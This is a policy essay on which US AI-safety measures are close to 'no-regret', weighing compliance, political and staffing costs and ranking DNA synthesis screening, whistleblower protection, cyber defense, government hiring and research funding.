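The state laws may also have helped and hindered stronger laws, because they gave companies a reason to ask Congress for national rules and for preemption of state ones. If Congress passed a modest federal law that blocked stronger state laws, the first state laws would have helped bring about both the national standard and the ban on states exceeding it.

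Researchers could test the effect on opinion much more directly by telling a random half of a group of voters or legislative staff that their state already has a frontier transparency law, then asking everyone whether they support licensing. If regulation fatigue is real, support should be lower among those who heard about the existing law. A third group could also be told how little that law requires, since telling people how little the nudge would do restored support for the carbon tax.

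## Which costs critics and proponents count

Whether an AI measure looks no-regret depends partly on which of its costs people count. Six come up in the debate: companies' spending on compliance, innovation that a rule prevents or delays, political capital, legislative time, regulators' attention, and future options that a measure closes off. Someone writing about a measure can mention a cost, put a number on it, or let it change the recommendation. Changing the recommendation is the hardest test of whether the writer has counted a cost, because it is easy to acknowledge one and still give the same advice.

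To some extent, each side counts the costs that support its conclusion. Critics of regulation tend to count compliance costs and lost innovation, while supporters tend to play both down. But several writers count costs that hurt their own case.

### What SB 53 costs the state

The firmest cost figures are for running a law. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million on it in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to a California Legislature analysis. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it would need new funding to cover the cost. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster also proposed in the bill, but could not break the total down.

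An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have had companies send their incident reports to the attorney general. Legislators amended the bill on September 5 to send the reports to Cal OES instead, and the Assembly passed it a week later. The Legislature's final floor analysis repeated the Justice Department's cost figures but gave none for Cal OES, so legislators approved the bill without an official estimate for that office.

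The next year, the governor's budget proposal included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The proposal described the work as setting up channels for incident reports and risk summaries, and did not mention evaluating the submissions. For comparison, the same budget requested three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations. The Justice Department still wanted eight positions, at $2.2 million in the first year, even though Cal OES had taken over the incident reports. Enforcement may need all eight, but nobody seems to have revised the estimate when the work moved.

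The request totaled ten positions and about $2.8 million. A stricter regulator would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative for a state AI safety commission, which would certify companies' safety plans every year, delay some increases in AI capability and issue emergency orders. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, or between four and 35 times as much as SB 53. Companies would cover most of this through fees and penalties.

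These running costs are well documented but matter little to the choice between the two measures. In the earlier invented example, strict licensing was worth 40 units if AI may escape control and did 50 units of harm if it stays controllable. A $30 million expense would not change the mind of anyone who believes either number. The Legislative Analyst's Office also noted that companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the commission. This cost could be larger, but the office called it uncertain and gave no figure.

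### What companies would pay

SB 53's sponsors described its rules as "low-burden" and said they required little of large companies beyond what those companies already did voluntarily. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, also says the major developers already publish safety frameworks.

Estimates of compliance costs depend on whether they include work that companies already do. Suppose a company already spends 2,000 hours a year on its safety framework and a law would require 2,300. The law adds only 300 hours, but someone who counts everything it requires will report 2,300.

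The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks supporters are too dismissive of compliance costs. For AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an analyst asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The same analyst's earlier work for AEI, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, similarly asked models to play compliance officers at companies facing California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule.

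The analyst's two accounts of that earlier work differ slightly. A version posted on the forum LessWrong, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, says the models "consistently predicted much higher" compliance figures. The RAISE Act article says their estimates were often close to the official figures but higher for ongoing costs. A language model can produce a plausible number of hours, but it does so without timesheets or data on how much of the work a company already does. The analyst also called compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable," a fair warning about both sides' numbers.

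Cost estimates for a single bill can vary enormously. For AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, AEI used four models to estimate a cost of $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The economy-wide total ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars. Since the cost per firm varies only threefold, most of that uncertainty must come from the number of firms the bill would cover.

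Frontier transparency laws cover very few firms, and their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If one of these laws cost a company as much as the highest AB 1018 figure, it would cost $600,000 a year, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company covered. AB 1018 has different requirements, but compliance would have to cost about eight times that much to reach 1% of revenue. Compliance cost is therefore a weak objection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though it is a serious objection to a broad law that covers ordinary businesses.

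New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers share the full cost of the regulator, a new dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. The law doesn't specify an amount. If the office cost as much as California's budget request and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $470,000 a year. Charging developers spares taxpayers the expense, but the office still has to find people who can understand the reports.

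### Opportunity cost in Cato's paper

Critics worry more about innovation than about paperwork. R Street Institute's letter *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* warns that an early version of the RAISE Act would create "substantial obstacles to innovation." Joshua Levine developed the argument at length in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, a June 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

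Levine illustrates opportunity cost with a company's research budget, which can't pay for every project. He says the short-run cost of regulation is the expense of administering the rules plus the output that businesses give up, and the long-run cost is the products and inventions that never appear.

Levine cites forecasts that AI could raise global output by 2% to 10% within a few years. The cost of a law is the part of that gain it prevents or delays, which Levine doesn't estimate for any law. The paper also compares the United States with Europe, where regulators are more cautious. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and American startups attracted far more venture capital in 2023. Regulation may explain some of this gap, but so may Europe's many languages, smaller capital markets and separate national laws, so the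 comparison can't show how much a state transparency law would cost.

The research budget example applies just as well to a legislature's time as to a company's money, but Levine doesn't apply it that way. The paper counts lost private activity and the cost of administration, but not other government measures that the law displaces.

Levine notes that governments often lack technical talent and says states should deal with gaps in their capacity before creating new rules. But the paper then recommends regulatory sandboxes, programs that relax some rules for a company while officials watch what happens. Someone has to choose the companies, decide which rules to relax and study the results. That person would probably be one of the few technically skilled people the state employs, and Levine doesn't discuss what else they could be doing.

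### Displacement and the no-regret list

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the source of the "no regret" list, think there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits people lose when a policy restricts access to AI. This lost innovation is still one reason they oppose "nonproliferation," meaning policies that limit how many people or organizations can get powerful AI.

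They also argue that nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses," such as protecting the computer systems that attackers would target. They add that it would be counterproductive to relabel old dangers such as bioterrorism as AI risks and then prioritize AI-specific remedies.

The essay's own list of policies could also displace other work. Early warning systems, incident reporting, AI literacy and research funding all need officials' attention, and some are specific to AI. A health department that spends a year building a system to detect AI-assisted attacks has less time for ordinary outbreaks. The policies may also help each other, since research can improve a warning system. But the essay doesn't compare them with other uses of the same effort, though it does so for nonproliferation.

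Winter and Bullock at first seem to be the clearest example of ignoring political costs. They recommend "almost unlimited" spending of both money and political capital, and they treat harm to innovation as the only cost large enough to worry about. But a government can't choose to have more political capital the way it can choose to borrow more money.

Elsewhere in the same essay, though, scarce time and staff change their advice. They oppose a broad ban on state AI laws partly because Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they expect that the ban would be hard to reverse and that no substantial federal AI law would follow it soon. Because laws are hard to pass, they also want agencies, not statutes, to define which models a law covers. They think the federal government should collect companies' confidential reports, since most states couldn't process them securely or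 make much use of them.

Those are good uses of the argument, but Winter and Bullock don't apply it to their own proposals. They want Congress, which passes very few laws, to protect whistleblowers, put CAISI into law and enact reporting rules. One large bill could include all three, but supporters would then have to bargain over what else went into it, as happened with the June 2026 draft.

### Why governments neglect resilience

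In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

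Critics of restrictions on AI models argue that they would buy little time, because rivals can match the best models within months. Governments would then need ever harsher restrictions. They might have to ban open models, approve each release and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. New technologies would bring demands for similar restrictions, and the government's extra powers could become permanent. As a warning, critics recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

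They write that resilience, by contrast, "does not impose costs on AI companies." Their examples include testing the computer defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who find security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biology. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, the institutions with weak defenses and the suppliers that do the screening. But the claim is hard to reconcile with their 2025 list, which counts transparency rules and incident reporting as resilience measures, because AI companies would have to do that work.

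Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard, and they explain why governments have done so little to build it. A restriction requires only one decision by the executive branch, perhaps under emergency powers. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get warnings to thousands of local institutions. In the United States, too many people can block or delay each of these steps, and procedure has slowed the government down. Restrictions are also more satisfying morally, because they burden the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which people with opposed views of AI support.

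These obstacles count against their own recommendation and could change it. Suppose resilience funding needs five separate favorable decisions and a transparency law needs two, and each decision has an 80% chance of being favorable. The funding then has a 33% chance of success and the law 64%. In the earlier invented example, someone who thought the two states equally likely valued resilience funding at 5 units and the transparency law at 3.5. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, those values fall to 1.6 and 2.2, so the transparency law becomes the better choice.

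Kapoor and Narayanan lean toward resilience anyway. They argue that better policymaking would help with AI and every future technology, and that if restrictions are the main defense, the damage will be much worse when they fail. This is a good reason to improve policymaking, but doing so would take years. Someone who expects a crisis sooner might reasonably choose the measure that needs fewer people to agree. Kapoor and Narayanan partly account for this, since they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

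### Brundage on triage

Some people who fear a catastrophe have asked for less because time is short. Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, argued in early 2026 that governments had lost so much time that they could no longer deal with all of AI's risks. He hoped they could still remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that a slower technology would have allowed.

Brundage wrote in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. By then it had SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but he thought lobbyists had weakened them so badly that a company's safety policy could still be "garbage." Governments had also cut public health programs instead of preparing for pandemics, and had barely started to secure the open-source software that much of the internet depends on.

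There were too few qualified auditors to check hundreds of AI companies for every kind of risk, so he would apply triage, concentrating on the top few dozen companies, or fewer, and on a narrow set of dangers. He agreed that the 70th most capable company might soon be dangerous too, but he was not sure anyone would manage to audit even the seventh properly.

To illustrate the benefit of this choice, suppose there are 120 qualified auditors. If they check 300 companies for ten risks each in a year, they must do 3,000 reviews, with about two weeks of one person's time for each. If they check 24 companies for three risks each, they must do only 72 reviews, with 20 months of one person's time for each. The first plan would probably produce many superficial reports. The second would leave 276 companies unaudited, a loss Brundage openly accepts.

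He also accepts that governments will probably fail to prevent some very bad outcomes, such as an unjust economic transition or widespread addiction to AI, because they need to concentrate on the worst ones. A person who thinks those harms are more likely than a loss of control could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite priorities.

Brundage is less strict about political resources. He encourages policymakers to build on the state laws and also to pass a federal compromise before the midterm elections, without asking whether one effort would weaken the other. He calls the view that nothing can pass in an election year a self-fulfilling prophecy. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law a month after the election, as the pessimists had predicted, although their pessimism may have contributed to that outcome.

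Other safety advocates have changed their advice to account for different kinds of displacement. Leicht recommended spreading campaign money across many groups because he worried about political capital. Bullock opposed the June 2026 federal draft as written because it would have blocked future state laws. Some people who want a ban on superintelligence welcome weak laws but spend most of their working hours on strong ones.

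### The grades side by side

The table grades seven documents by the most consideration each gives to each cost. "Changes advice" means the cost affects at least one recommendation, and a dash means the document does not count the cost.

| Document | Compliance money | Lost innovation | Political capital | Legislative time | Regulator attention | Options closed off later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
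| California Legislature, final SB 53 analysis | Mentioned | Mentioned | — | — | Estimated | — |
| California Legislative Analyst's Office, AI commission | Mentioned | Mentioned | — | — | Estimated | — |
| Cato Institute | Changes advice | Changes advice | — | — | Changes advice | Changes advice |
| Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025 | Mentioned | Changes advice | Mentioned | — | Changes advice | Changes advice |
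| Winter and Bullock | Estimated | Changes advice | Mentioned | Changes advice | Changes advice | Changes advice |
| Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026 | Changes advice | Changes advice | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Changes advice |
| Brundage | — | — | Mentioned | Changes advice | Changes advice | Changes advice |

Some of these grades are generous. Winter and Bullock's only estimate of compliance costs is a remark that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required a few emails. The 2025 essay earns its grade on regulator attention for its argument against nonproliferation, not for anything it says about its own list. The shortage Brundage describes is of private auditors, who would do work that a regulator might otherwise do.

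The official documents give numbers but make no recommendations. California's analysts have to report what a measure would cost the government, so they count salaries and positions. The recommendations come from the essays, which mostly don't give numbers, so the argument is seldom decided by costs that anyone has measured.

### Where the cynical view fails

The cynic is right about lost innovation, which changes the advice of everyone in the table who opposes strict regulation but plays no part in Brundage's. He mentions benefits that society will miss, but he blames a lack of effort, not regulation.

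Proponents of modest measures discuss the political costs more than Cato does, though a cynic would expect the reverse because those costs could help a critic's case. Levine could have supported the Cato paper's call for restraint by arguing that an AI law takes up time a state needs for housing or schools. Kapoor and Narayanan describe in detail the obstacles to carrying out the policy they favor. Brundage runs AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, yet he argues for auditing fewer companies.

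Critics also differ in which costs they count. In *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the Reason Foundation objected that an earlier version of the act left enforcement to the discretion of state agencies and never defined an "unreasonable risk." This cost, a loss of control by elected legislators, is not among the six in the table. The objection also conflicts with Winter and Bullock's advice to let agencies update definitions. Their approach gives up some legislative control to save legislative time, a trade they acknowledge and think worthwhile.

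Writers tend to cite displacement against measures they already oppose. Kapoor and Narayanan cite it against nonproliferation, and Winter and Bullock cite scarce legislative time against broad preemption. When a political cost counts against their own proposals, writers tend to mention it without discussing it further. Brundage is the main exception in the table, and Leicht and Bullock are exceptions outside it.

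### Putting a number on the political costs

None of these documents estimates the value of what a measure displaces. California's ten positions show how much staff time SB 53 might use, but not what those people would otherwise have done. Winter and Bullock's figure of 27 laws shows that legislative time is scarce, but not how much of it an AI bill takes. The nearest figures for political capital are campaign spending and the number of advocates, and neither measures how much support a bill uses up.

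Economists can value something scarce that nobody sells by working out how much better the result would be with one more unit of it. They call this value a shadow price. In the earlier invented example, someone who puts the chance of AI escaping control at 10% would get 5.8 units from one legislative slot and 8.1 from two, so the second slot is worth 2.3 units. Someone who puts the chance at 90% would get 31 units from one slot and 35.7 from two, so the second slot is worth 4.7 units, about twice as much.

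An official can count salaries without deciding who is right about AI, but the value of a place on the legislative agenda depends on the answer. A neutral analyst who published a single estimate of that value would be taking a side in the argument that no-regret measures are supposed to avoid.

An analyst could publish quantities, such as committee hours or expert staff time, and let readers decide how much those are worth. California's Department of Justice came close to doing this when it said it could not absorb the cost of SB 53. Legislators could have asked which work would stop if the department received no new funding.

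## The measures that come closest to no-regret

Nobody can prove that a measure is strictly no-regret without putting a value on everything it displaces. But four questions can pick out the measures that probably displace least:

1. Is it better than inaction, both if AI stays controllable and if it may escape control?
2. Which scarce resource does it share with other measures?
3. Does it close off later choices?
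4. Does it add to the resource it uses?

A measure that passes the first question is no-regret in the weak sense. The fourth question matters because some measures replace the resources they use, as when experts spend a year training more experts.

### Whistleblower protection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of his equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law offered him little protection, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind weren't illegal.

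Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. His cosponsors included Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Republican Josh Hawley, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would cover employees who report a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, even if the company broke no law. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Employees who faced retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains.

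The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee. A month later, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year after that, the committee still hadn't acted. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It has now been pending for more than 18 months and will expire with this Congress in January.

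The bill does well on all four questions. Even if AI is controllable, an insider might report stolen technology or a chatbot that encourages delusions. Agencies would need little time to handle a few reports a year, and an insider could save them time by telling them which of a company's filings to doubt. Congress could strengthen the law later.

Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could object that the law would protect people who raise alarms about imaginary dangers. Companies might keep a bad employee for fear of a lawsuit, especially since employees would have six years to sue. But an employee's belief in the danger would have to be reasonable, and a company could still dismiss people for other reasons. Reporting to officials and managers also puts trade secrets at less risk than leaking to the press.

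If AI may escape control, a more worrying drawback is that companies might respond to the law by telling fewer employees about alarming test results. The people who ran the tests would still know the results, though, and could report them.

The benefit may be modest, because retaliation is hard to prove. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection, and Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody outside the company can establish whether that is true.

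### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Screening means checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2006, a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting, as Mehta and Hopkins recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). Many suppliers have since screened orders voluntarily.

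In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the "no regret" list, and executives of several DNA suppliers also signed. The signatories wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI" (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI executives' signatures are weak evidence, since their companies would bear almost none of the cost. The suppliers' signatures count for more, but large suppliers that already screen would gain from a rule that burdened their cheaper rivals.

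The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

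The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes. This gap is more serious than that share suggests, because an attacker doesn't choose a supplier at random. If four suppliers in five screen reliably, an attacker who picks blindly gets caught 80% of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen never gets caught. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio therefore wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and attackers to be unable to tell which ones don't (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

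Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026. The other, introduced in the House on August 31, is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. That committee also has the FRONTIER Act, so the House bill competes with it for hearings. The two would also compete for staff, because NIST, which houses CAISI, would have to test the screening software.

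If AI is controllable, the main burden would fall on small suppliers and on researchers who have to wait for their orders. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that larger companies find compliance easier, so a rule could entrench them. They think public standards and a bigger market of outside screening firms would help small suppliers comply without building their own systems. Pathogen misuse was a risk long before today's AI, so a person who expects little from AI could still think the delay worthwhile.

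If AI may escape human control, screening DNA orders doesn't address most of the danger. AI could also design harmful sequences that don't resemble anything on a government list. NIST is developing tests of what a sequence does, which would be harder to evade. Screening is still useful because even a very capable model would need some way to turn a digital design into a physical organism, and screening makes one of those ways harder.

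A US law could have wide effects abroad because American customers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, and any supplier that wanted their business would have to comply. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen.

### Defending hospitals, utilities and small agencies

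In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to test the defenses of hospitals and power grids and find weaknesses before attackers do. They argue that software has already survived a similar change in how flaws are found. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have gained more from these tools than attackers have, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

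That history is encouraging for companies with security teams, but less so for a rural hospital. An AI can find a hundred flaws in the hospital's systems overnight, and there may be only one technician to fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier transitions were rough. Fifteen-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The federal government has started with coordination. A June executive order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity with companies and infrastructure operators (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The White House announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A clearinghouse can spread warnings quickly, but someone still has to install the fixes.

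A person who fears a loss of control has good reason to worry about this measure, because it could put powerful AI agents inside the power grid, where an uncontrollable model would do the most harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's own 2025 list reflects this problem. They call incentives for defenders to adopt AI "no regret" but put wide availability of AI for defense among the policies to pursue cautiously.

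The best reply is to separate finding flaws from running the system. A specialist can use AI to examine a copy of a hospital's software and send the hospital an ordinary patch, without giving an AI agent any control. The patch would help against either a criminal or an escaped model. With this separation, cyber defense is clearly better than inaction in both cases. It needs a lot of money and many security specialists, but each attack it prevents saves specialists the work of cleaning up.

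### Research money and government experts

Congress approves research funding more easily than the other candidates. The spending package for fiscal year 2026 set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on measuring AI and $30 million for a pilot program that gives researchers shared AI resources, along with CAISI's $10 million, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The president had asked for deep cuts to federal science, but lawmakers from both parties largely refused. Only some of this money pays for research on serious risks.

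If AI may escape control, some of this research could make things worse. Better ways to measure a model's abilities also help people trying to extend them, and shared computers can support any kind of AI research. A defender can reply that companies spend vastly more on making AI capable, so $95 million would hardly speed them up. By the same reasoning, though, the money would do little for safety unless it funds work that companies neglect.

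Grants eventually add to the supply of experts by funding the training of new researchers. In the first year, though, a grant mostly pays an existing expert to change subjects.

Hiring experts into government adds to regulators' attention more directly, and the DNA policy shows how much that could matter. The White House issued the policy 15 months after its deadline. Mehta and Hopkins blame staff and budget cuts for stalling other biosecurity work at the health department. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance less than two weeks before the previous screening rules were due to become stricter on October 13, 2026.

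Congress lacks experience as well as staff. Senate employees can use three AI chat services, but the official in charge of the chamber's cybersecurity hasn't approved agents such as Claude Code, NPR reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). There are good reasons to keep agents away from confidential files, but letting staff try them on separate computers would avoid much of the risk and cost very little.

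In November, members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. According to Lau and colleagues, they plan to consult their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when an AI system malfunctions. Consulting contacts is faster than hiring, but Congress would sometimes be asking the company involved to explain its own accident.

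The most serious objection to government hiring again comes from people who fear losing control of AI. A safety researcher who leaves an AI company to write federal guidance no longer tests that company's next model, and that testing might have mattered more than the guidance. The government can reduce this loss by recruiting biologists, security engineers and auditors from elsewhere, but some jobs need people who have worked on the most capable models.

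### Routes that avoid a separate law

Supporters can sometimes avoid the fight for floor time, but each way of doing so uses up something else.

Privately funded work can start immediately. Sentinel Bio funds DNA security, and Anthropic and OpenAI have programs to help defenders find software flaws. This work uses donors' money and specialists' time, and private funders can't compel anyone. However much a foundation spends on better screening software, a supplier that skips screening can undercut one that pays for it. The AI companies can also choose whom to help and stop when they like.

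Agencies can use powers they already have, as the White House did with DNA screening. That saves legislative time but takes agency staff time, and a later president can undo the result. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he left the standing of the 2024 screening rules in doubt. The new policy also makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

Supporters can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass. A law restricting the use of equipment from certain biotechnology companies in federally funded work passed this way in December 2025, as part of the annual defense bill (K&L Gates, *BIOSECURE Act*, 2026). Research money gets through in spending bills for the same reason.

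This route uses up party leaders' goodwill and space in the bill, and it exposes a measure to unrelated fights. In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill that included a program for tracking AI incidents in the military. Senate Democrats had just blocked debate on the Senate's version over the total budget and military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By late November, lawmakers wanted to add provisions from at least four bills on chip exports.

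### Why popular measures don't pass

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on DNA screening in the four years from 2022, compared with 3 between 2006 and 2018. The recent actions include executive orders, reports, letters and several bills, but no law requiring private buyers to use suppliers that screen. If so many people agree, it is puzzling that Congress hasn't passed one.

Perhaps these measures carry more political risk than their supporters admit. For example, one data center bill would have required utility regulators only to consider charging large power users for the upgrades they need. It passed the House 417 to 3, but on September 30 it got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of what it needed, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Democrats said they wanted a mandatory rule. They also knew that a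 victory could help the bill's sponsor, Jon Husted, keep his seat in a close election. So if even a modest measure passes, its opponents could lose a stronger law, an election, or both.

The other explanation is that nobody wants these measures badly enough. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that in its last week before the election, the Senate used unanimous consent to pass a bill transferring a reservoir to the city of Ouray, Colorado, while senators blocked the Kids Online Safety Act and several other bills that needed the same consent. The city wanted the reservoir bill, and no senator objected. In January, the Senate had unanimously passed a bill against AI-enabled sexual exploitation, after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok that had identifiable victims and angered the public.

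For DNA screening, the lack of a constituency seems the better explanation. Major suppliers want a law, so industry opposition is probably not the main obstacle, but people who avoid a pandemic because of screening won't know that it protected them. It is harder to tell for the whistleblower bill, because one senator's objection can stop a bill that the other 99 support.

AI bills also compete for limited legislative time. In mid-September the House had one week in session left before the election, and its members were promoting at least four rival AI bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

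Under all three explanations, popular measures take more work than they appear to. If a bill lacks a constituency, advocates have to build one, which uses working hours they would also need for an audit law.

### A tentative ranking

The ranking below starts with the measures that seem least likely to displace something better. It assumes that Congress extends DNA screening to private buyers and that hospitals get help fixing their systems, not just lists of flaws.

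| Rank | Measure | Better than inaction under both views? | Main resource it shares | Closes off later choices? | Adds to what it uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DNA screening | Yes | NIST staff and committee time | Very little | A little, by building a market for screening services |
| 2 | Whistleblower protection | Yes, modestly | Legislative time | No | Yes, by showing investigators where to look |
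| 3 | Cyber defense | Yes, if AI agents don't run the systems | Money and security specialists | Only if institutions come to depend on AI agents | Yes, by preventing emergencies |
| 4 | Government hiring | Yes, for people who trust the government | Technical experts | No | Yes, after a year or two |
| 5 | Research on AI risks | Probably | Researchers' time | No | Yes, but slowly |

There is a fairly strong case for ranking DNA screening and whistleblower protection as the top two, because most of the drafting is done and neither needs many of the people who can evaluate frontier models. Their order is much less certain. Someone who expects a loss of control within two years might put whistleblower protection first, since it could expose many kinds of danger, while screening blocks only one.

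The bottom three could easily change places. Research would move up if the money went mainly to neglected safety problems, and cyber defense would move down if hospitals couldn't install the fixes. Government hiring is the hardest to place because the other measures depend on it. If a few more experts could have brought the DNA policy out a year earlier, hiring them would have been worth at least as much as that year of screening. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, which will be a useful test of whether NIST has enough people to make it work.
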